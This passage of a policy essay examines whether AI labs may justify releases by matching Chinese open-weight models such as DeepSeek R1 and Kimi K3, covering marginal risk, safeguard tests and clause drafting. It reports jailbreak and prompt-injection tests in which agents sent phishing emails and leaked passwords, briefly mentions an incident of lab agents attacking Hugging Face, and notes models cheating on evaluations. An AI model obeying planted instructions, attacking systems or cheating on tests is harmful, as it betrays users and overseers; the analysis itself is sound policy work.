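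The order of the releases also changes how much each model adds, though the total is 3.1 points either way. If the open model comes first, it adds 3 points and the Western model then adds 0.1. If the Western model comes first, it adds 0.25 and the open model then adds 2.85. Each lab therefore looks better if it releases second, and a lab that follows a matching rule always releases second.

The argument is sound for R1 but hardly needed. Anthropic found that R1 posed no materially new national security risk, so its release can't have changed $b$ much. An equally capable Western model with safeguards would have added little risk even if DeepSeek had never published anything. The argument matters more for the Chinese models of 2026. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which they took to show that it could attack small,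 weakly defended company systems by itself.

### Where the argument fails

The calculation covers misuse, or harm done by people who use a released model. It doesn't cover a lab losing control of a model during training or internal testing. Releasing R1's weights didn't make any other lab's training safer. Neither the existence of comparable open models nor a matching rule that limits only releases protects against an accident like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

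Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also leave loss of control out of *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by Zhipu and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They argue that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than a closed release would. That may be true, but comparing two ways of releasing a model doesn't show how dangerous it was to build.

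The argument also fails if the new model is stronger than the open one at the dangerous task, and an overall match can easily hide this. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's model scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On the Chrome exploit test that Kimi K3 also took, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. A lab with a model like Opus 4.8 could have cited GLM-5.2 as its equal in science while offering hackers something nearly twice as good by this measure. The comparison therefore has to use the dangerous skill itself, which is the one skill developers have least reason to advertise. (Zhipu published no results of its own on hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.2.)

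$b$ is also hard to estimate. Testing the open model as released gives only a minimum, because attackers can retrain it. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. But they also point out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so an amateur may get much less out of them. However, one skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else, which weakens this protection. A careful lab would estimate $b$ separately for amateurs and experts, and expect the amateur's figure to rise in the months after a release.

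All this assumes that the weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot published them after the British and American assessment. Before then, Moonshot could have blocked a user, added a filter or withdrawn the model, so the baseline was not yet permanent.

Safeguards are worth keeping even for a lab that is fairly confident its new model exactly matches the open one at the dangerous task. If the match were exact, $m-b$ would be zero and the safeguards would make no difference, so a lab could argue for dropping them. But no lab can measure a match that precisely. Suppose a lab believes its model gives attackers a 4% chance of success, the same as the open model, but the true figure is 6%. The new model then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk with safeguards and 2 points without them.

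### How small additions add up

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises attackers' success rate by less than 0.5 percentage points over the previous model. If ten labs release models in turn and each raises the rate by 0.3 points, all ten comply, but the rate goes from 1% to 4%.

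Chinese and Western labs can produce such a sequence by citing each other. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier, arguing that they add little to what is already available. A Western lab can then treat those open models as its own baseline. The Chinese lab's claim is weaker, because a well-guarded closed model raises the baseline only slightly, to 1.25% in the example, and an open model that follows it still adds 2.85 points. Zhipu would need to compare its model with what attackers can actually get from Claude or GPT, which is much less than those models can do.

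One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest open release. Anthropic did this under its 2024 policy, measuring help with weapons against the online resources of 2023. In the sequence of ten, a fixed baseline would show a 3-point increase by the last release, and somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable. Tse and colleagues ask for something weaker, a periodic review of whether the trend has changed what the right threshold is.

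### What tests of Chinese safeguards found

The argument assumes that the open model has weak safeguards, or that attackers can easily remove them. On 31 January 2025, soon after R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported testing it with 50 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models showed at least partial resistance, according to Fortune (2025).

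Dario Amodei gave ChinaTalk a similar account a few days later. Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He gave no figures, but said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He said he didn't think current models were dangerous in this way, though they might be later that year or the next. So he was criticising DeepSeek more for its lack of care than for any harm R1 could yet do.

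*Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) reports that Anthropic gave R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and the model refused 4 of them. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, about three times as many. They still answered about half of the questions, though specialists had rated the set as concerning. Amodei's "no blocks" described an earlier version of R1 and perhaps different questions, so it doesn't contradict these results.

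The US government was slower to publish. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI published a report on DeepSeek at the end of September 2025. It found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords.

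The Commerce Department presented these findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Cisco sells security products, so all three had reasons to report a weakness. Still, they found the same one using different tests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, which may have had further filters. Testing the weights is the right way to judge marginal risk, because attackers can also run them without those filters.

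Results for later models are more mixed:

| Model | What testers found |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Refused every plainly harmful request, but its safeguards failed in 98 to 100% of adversarial tests |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a public jailbreak, but never refused to build exploits when the request had no malicious wording |
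| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Did not refuse to build exploits or carry out simulated attacks |

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, is the source of the V4 Pro results. The government's report on that model, from CAISI, gave only capability and cost figures, so its readers would have learned nothing about the model's safeguards.

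CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though still much more often than American ones. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. This is progress since R1, and it makes "Chinese models have no safeguards" a bad premise for a rule written in 2026. But CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because people who run open weights themselves can remove the refusals. GLM-5.2's safeguards therefore matter less to marginal risk than they would in a closed model.

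Chinese institutes test these models too. In July 2025 CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT put nine of them in its medium-risk category and that it reports most of its test results without naming the models.

### What Chinese developers have promised

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk they would not accept and to plan what they would do if a model reached them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) lists Zhipu as the only Chinese company among the leading developers that signed, and reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies.

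In December 2024, a month before it released R1, DeepSeek signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), along with 16 other companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu. Moonshot and Xiaomi are not on the list of first signatories. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses, tell the public about limitations and risks, and adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".

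Singer says the main difference from Seoul is that the Chinese text doesn't commit companies to setting red lines and saying what happens when a model reaches one. He suggests that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and didn't want to appear to be overregulating. But he thinks the promises carried more weight in China than a voluntary pledge would in America, because the industry ministry backed the alliance and some of the alliance's earlier work had become regulation.

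It is hard to say whether DeepSeek broke its promise with R1, because it had promised to test its models but not to reach any particular standard. DeepSeek could have run the tests, found that R1 blocked nothing, and released it anyway without breaking the promise as worded. Its promise to be open about safety measures is easier to check. Clark told Congress in September 2025 that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing it did, if any.

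AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the signatories renewed the Chinese commitments in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek did not take part. It also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments it had signed, though it described compliance elsewhere as patchy too.

Zhipu has recently done more. The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. It recommends that developers publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. Zhipu had already staged the release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Zhipu's service, and Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is a sensible way to release a model that may be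 close to the best American ones at building exploits. However, the framework's recommendations are for developers in general, and it doesn't commit Zhipu to following them for every release.

Moonshot also seems to have changed its approach. In late October, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the company was curbing Kimi's use for cyber offence.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison across countries. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its grades from July 2026 are low for everyone:

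| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Zhipu and Alibaba got better marks than Meta for current harms and better overall marks than xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek and xAI both fell from a D in the previous edition to an F. The full version of the index describes Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers. Reviewers for the previous edition (2025) praised some practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. A company can therefore score poorly on voluntary commitments and still have legal duties that its American rivals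 don't have.

### Should careless labs count as rivals?

Some drafters will want to leave a lab off the list if its safeguards are weak, because otherwise the least careful developer's release can allow every other lab to release a matching model. Anthropic, for example, could tell Congress that R1 lacked basic protections while citing R1 to justify a release of its own.

DeepSeek's R1 affects the world whether or not anyone approves of its maker. A ceiling is meant to stop a lab from advancing what the public can do with AI, and R1 had already advanced it by the time a Western lab could respond. Leaving DeepSeek off the list of rivals would not take R1 away from attackers, and it could delay a safer alternative for ordinary customers. A business that builds an agent on R1-0528 because no comparable guarded model is on sale runs a much greater risk of having that agent hijacked.

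Exclusion is also hard to apply fairly. Requiring an overall grade above F would exclude DeepSeek, but also xAI and Mistral, and it would keep Zhipu and Alibaba. Requiring a C or better would leave only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a rule written by one of those three would count only the other two as rivals. Moonshot and Xiaomi have no grade in the index. Requiring safeguards that users can't remove would exclude nearly every open model, including those OpenAI released in August 2025. Any of these tests might be defensible, but none separates Chinese labs from Western ones.

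The marginal-risk argument has the opposite fault, because it makes the most careless lab the most useful rival. Suppose the open model's developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable protections for open weights, and the attackers' success rate with that model falls from 4% to 2%. With the guarded Western model also available, they now succeed 2.2% of the time instead of 4.1%. Everyone is much safer, but the Western lab's added risk has doubled, from 0.1 points to 0.2. A lab whose permission depended on low marginal risk would have a reason to hope that DeepSeek stayed careless. (Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, so this is a flaw in the rule, not an accusation.)

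On balance, the reply is stronger than the case for exclusion, because a lab with weak safeguards can still be a capability rival. Weak safeguards do affect how much harm a Western release would add, so the Western lab should have to show that its model is no better than the open one at the dangerous tasks and that its own safeguards work. If it can't show both, it can't justify its release by pointing out that DeepSeek published R1 without effective safeguards.

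## Writing the clause and applying it to DeepSeek-R1

Once a company has decided that a careless lab can still be a capability rival, it has to put its list of rivals into words. The clause around the list can be short:

> The company will not release a model that scores higher on the tests named below than the best model a rival has already released.

"Released" is easier to define than "rival", but it still needs a definition because labs often give a new model to only some customers at first, as OpenAI did with o1. A workable definition is that anyone who pays the advertised price can use the model.

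### What makes a lab Chinese

A company needs a definition of "Chinese lab" only if its clause treats those labs differently, for instance by leaving them off the list or requiring better evidence of their scores. The company could define the term by a lab's headquarters, its owners, the location of its computers or its ties to the state.

Headquarters are the easiest to check. Nobody disputes that DeepSeek is in Hangzhou and Moonshot in Beijing. But companies can set up subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude, and some were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled by owners in a barred region, wherever it operates (also reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned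 Firms*, 2025). That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters there. Chhabra's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) says no other frontier AI company had such a rule.

Anthropic wrote the rule to decide who may buy its services, but the ownership test would also work in a matching clause, because it uses a fixed threshold that outsiders can often check. The test has some gaps. Alibaba has no majority owner, so it counts as Chinese only because of its headquarters. A Singapore lab that a Chinese founder owns personally isn't owned by a Chinese *company*, though Anthropic's broader wording about control might cover it. Indirect ownership is also ambiguous. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a lab, it controls the lab but its share is only 36%. A drafter should say whether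 control or the share counts.

The location of a lab's computers is a poor test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Chinese labs have rented chips elsewhere in Asia, so under this test the same developer could count as Chinese for one model and not for the next. Outsiders also rarely learn where a company trained a model. State ties are too broad a test. Anthropic argues that the law can compel companies under Chinese control to cooperate with intelligence services. If so, all of them have state ties, and the test adds nothing to asking whether a company is under Chinese control. If government contracts count as ties, Anthropic has them too, since it sells Claude to American agencies.

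Headquarters and ownership together give a usable definition:

> A Chinese developer is one headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong, or one that companies or residents of those places control through a majority stake or a chain of majority stakes, wherever it operates.

The company should use the same definition in its terms of sale. Otherwise it could treat a Singapore subsidiary as Chinese when the subsidiary wants to buy access, but as Singaporean when the subsidiary's model would raise the ceiling, choosing whichever definition gives the result it wants.

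### Five ways to write the list

The simplest list includes everyone:

> A rival is any developer in any country, except one that the company controls.

This follows what people can already use, and nobody has to argue about nationality. Its weakness is that a longer list gives the company more chances to find an overrated model. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. When Alibaba released it in September 2025, the best released model was GPT-5, at 150. A company that quoted the top of the interval could claim that Alibaba had passed everyone by almost 8 points. One warning sign is a company citing a developer that it never includes in the product comparisons in its advertising.

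A company worried about an international race might count only developers under its own government:

> A rival is any developer with its headquarters in the company's own country.

If the clause counts only labs in the same country as rivals, one legislature can bind them all, and a Chinese release can't give an American lab permission to release anything. But a French company such as Mistral would have almost no rivals and so almost no permission to release. Google is also hard to classify, because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both Britain and the United States.

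Leaving developers off the list can only lower the ceiling, so a company can't use this wording to justify a release. But it can take credit for ignoring Chinese labs while they trail, then amend the clause when one of them takes the lead. An amendment within weeks of a strong Chinese release would be a sign of this. The drafter can make this harder by having amendments take effect only after six months.

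Inflated scores call for a different condition:

> A rival's model counts from the day on which two testers that the company neither pays nor chooses have published its scores on the tests named below.

This would have guarded against DeepSeek's generous figures for V4 Pro, but it causes delay. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published results for R1 on 5 March 2025, 44 days after the release. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that on six realistic AI research tasks R1 did about as well as GPT-4o and much worse than o1 or the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR cautioned that it had made only a moderate effort to get the model's best performance. A company that wanted R1 to count would have preferred the Chatbot Arena votes of 24 January, which put R1 level with o1.

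A company can therefore abuse this version by choosing a test that is likely to give the result it wants. Signs of this include naming its testers only after their results are out, or leaving out conflicting published results. The wait may also get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is getting harder to measure public models' abilities relevant to AI research.

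A lab whose models others copy needs protection against matching its own work. Nobody can observe how many points a rival gained by copying, but a company can count suspicious exchanges in its logs, so the clause can start from those:

> A rival's model does not count if the company's logs link its developer to more than a million exchanges with the company's models in the year before the rival model's release, unless an outside examiner finds that those exchanges made little difference.

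The million is only an example. The obvious way for a company to abuse the clause is to stop searching its logs, so the examiner should have access to them whether or not the company suspects anything. Another sign of abuse is a company that complains publicly about a developer's copying but treats that developer as independent when it wants to release a model. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that Chinese labs were using distillation to "freeload off of" American investment. Under this version of the clause, Anthropic would have to check whether any Chinese model it cited had been built that way.

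The last version leaves out careless developers:

> A rival is any developer whose released model refuses harmful requests about as reliably as the company's own, in the same published tests.

Other companies then can't use a developer with poor filters to justify their own releases. The main objection, covered in the last section, is that people can still use a model left off the list. Comparing rivals with the company's own model also rewards carelessness, because a company with weaker safeguards can count more rivals. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so users could strip out the filters just as DeepSeek's users could. Meta might have counted DeepSeek as comparable when OpenAI could not. A fixed standard avoids this, but the company might set it after seeing which rival it needs to count. If the same developer passes for one release and fails for the next with no new test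 results in between, the company is probably setting the standard to suit each release.

### The verdict on R1

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a comparison of all the labs on one scale. Epoch sets the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI gives more weight to hard benchmarks and warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score even if it is very good in its own field. These are the best scores for models that each developer had released by 20 January 2025, from the September 2026 data:

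| Developer | Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 | 124.3 to 136.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 129.9 to 138.7 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |

The data don't include scores for R1-Zero, Google's experimental reasoning model from December 2024, or the version of o3 that OpenAI announced that month. The version of Google's model released on 21 January scored 136.2, so the missing score would probably not raise Google's figure by much. The only o3 score, 147.1, is for the April 2025 release. A lab deciding in January 2025 had none of these figures, so the verdicts below are those of an auditor with hindsight.

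Each cell in the next table gives a lab's ceiling, then whether the lab could release a new model at o1's level, and then whether it could release one at o3's level.

| Who counts as a rival | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 139.7: no, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no |
| Developers under the same government | 135.2: no, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no |
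| Independently tested models | 135.2: no, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no |
| Models not copied from the lab's own | 135.2 or 139.7: no, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no |
| Developers with comparable safeguards | 135.2: no, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no | 142.7: yes, no |

The table treats Google as American and assumes that OpenAI's safeguards were comparable to those of the other three. The row for independently tested models also assumes that two outside testers had published scores for o1, which developers had been able to use for 34 days. If the testers had covered only older models, the other labs' ceilings would have fallen to about 137, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024. R1 had been out for less than a day, so it couldn't have qualified.

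R1 made no difference to what Google, Anthropic or Meta could release under any of the five versions. According to Epoch AI, o1 led the index for a little over three months, including 20 January, so all three labs could cite it to justify an o1-level release without pointing to DeepSeek.

OpenAI couldn't cite o1, so its position depended on whether R1 counted. Counting R1 would have let OpenAI release another model at up to 139.7 instead of 135.2, a difference of about four months of progress. Under the version of the clause that excludes copies, whether R1 counts depends on evidence about distillation that OpenAI never published.

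Even with R1 on the list, a second OpenAI model at o1's level would have scored 3 points too high. The verdict could change if the clause treated near ties as matches. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, the intervals for R1 and o1 overlap, so OpenAI could have called the two models equal. In the September 2026 edition, the intervals narrowly fail to overlap. No American rival's interval reaches o1's in either edition, so OpenAI couldn't have claimed a tie without R1. A separate ceiling for mathematics would have helped OpenAI more, since R1 had matched o1 in that subject.

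This question became practical on 31 January, when OpenAI released o3-mini, which scores 141.5. Under a matching rule, o3-mini would have been 1.8 points over the ceiling with R1 on the list. Without R1, Google's updated reasoning model, which had come out by then, would have set the ceiling, and o3-mini would have been 5.3 points over it.

Under the clause, R1's release would not have allowed any lab to release a model at o3's level. The low end of o3's interval is 145.3, above the high end of both R1's (140.8) and o1's (143.7), so even a generous margin of error wouldn't have closed the gap. If the clause had counted models that rivals had announced but not released, Google, Anthropic and Meta could have cited o3 itself, but that would have had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

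The versions agree about three of the four labs, so a drafter can choose among them mainly by how hard they are to abuse. The clause could count models from every developer, as long as they have independent scores and were not copied from the company's own. That would avoid arguments about nationality and the worst ways of inflating a ceiling. The company should judge safeguards separately, for the reasons in the last section.

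### The same clause in late 2026

By 13 August 2026 the best Chinese model on the index was Kimi K3, at 157.3. Epoch AI's data give these ceilings under a rule that counts every developer:

| Lab | Its own best score | Ceiling without Chinese labs | Ceiling with Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Google | 157.1 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
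| Meta | 155.2 | 162.5 | 162.5 |

Including Chinese labs didn't change any lab's ceiling, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models set the ceilings. Kimi K3 was level with Google's best model and ahead of Meta's, but it would have needed another 4.4 points, or about four months of progress, to raise even Anthropic's ceiling. The other four versions can only shorten the list, so they couldn't have given a Chinese model more influence.

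The autumn releases aren't in those data, but the available scores show the same pattern. Bogaart and colleagues put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on Epoch's index in November, a record. It also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On that index, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models ahead of the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model. Whether or not it beat Fable 5.2, an American lab still set Anthropic's ceiling.

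Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is harder to check. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the model, released the day before GPT-6.2 Astra, as available only through Alibaba's paid service. A clause that requires independent scores would exclude it until outsiders have tested it.

Chinese models can still raise a ceiling for a single skill. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Tencent's Hy4 came first in a blind test judged by 213 financial professionals. If a company set a separate ceiling for finance and accepted that test, Hy4 would raise that ceiling for every Western lab in the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a different finance benchmark, but that alone doesn't show that it ranked first. A company that sets a ceiling for each skill therefore has to choose its tests before it knows which models win them.

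The list for safeguards would be different again. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 did not raise any lab's overall ceiling, but in a controlled test by Epoch it built working exploits for six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A Western lab assessing how much danger its own model adds would have to account for GLM-5.3.

### What to write down at each release

A company that follows the clause should complete a record of each release before the model goes out. Otherwise it can release the model first and look for a suitable rival afterwards. The record starts with the date of the decision and the planned release date.

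Next, the company should name the comparison model, its exact version, its developer and the date customers could first use it. It should also give the ceiling both with and without Chinese labs. In most of the cases above, the two figures would be the same, and readers would know that a statement about Chinese competition had no bearing on the release. Where the figures differ, the company should add its evidence that the Chinese model wasn't a copy of its own.

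Outsiders need more detail about the tests than a score, and METR's notes on its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models are a good example. METR ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, for 1,048 runs per model, and published the settings it used and the service through which it reached the models. It also used another AI model to look for cheating and gave runs with cheating a score of zero. A company should record the same details for its own model and the rival's, and say which tests it kept private.

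According to thezvi, OpenAI has suggested another measure of progress, the perplexity of its base models, which is how badly they predict the next word of a text. A matching rule could use this measure only if rivals published their own models' perplexity on the same text.

A company has the most room to favor itself in how it treats the margin of error. A rule that treats two models as equal whenever their intervals overlap is far too loose. The interval for o3-mini overlaps with the one for Google's reasoning model of January 2025, although o3-mini scored 5.3 points higher. The less anyone knows about a rival's model, the wider its interval and the easier it is to claim a tie. If the company instead uses the low end of the rival's interval as its ceiling, uncertainty counts against the release. A lab matching o1 would then have had a ceiling of 140.9 instead of 142.7, a difference of about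 six weeks of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a better tool, a new version of Epoch's index that allows direct comparisons between two models. With it, a company could commit in advance to releasing a model only if it is, say, at least 80% likely to be no better than the rival's.

Scores can also change when the model stays the same. Epoch AI reported the top score on its index as 174 on 11 November 2026, but its *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* gave the top score as 173 later that month. The company should therefore name the edition of the index in its record and keep a copy of the data.

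Finally, the record should name who approved the release and who objected. Anthropic's policy requires board approval of a Risk Report only when marginal risk plays a major role. A matching clause could require board approval whenever a release depends on a single rival, as an OpenAI release at R1's level would have in January 2025. Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review of its procedures about once a year and lets staff report breaches anonymously, including to someone who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The outside reviewer could check that each record existed before the release it covers and ask the people who signed it why they chose that rival.
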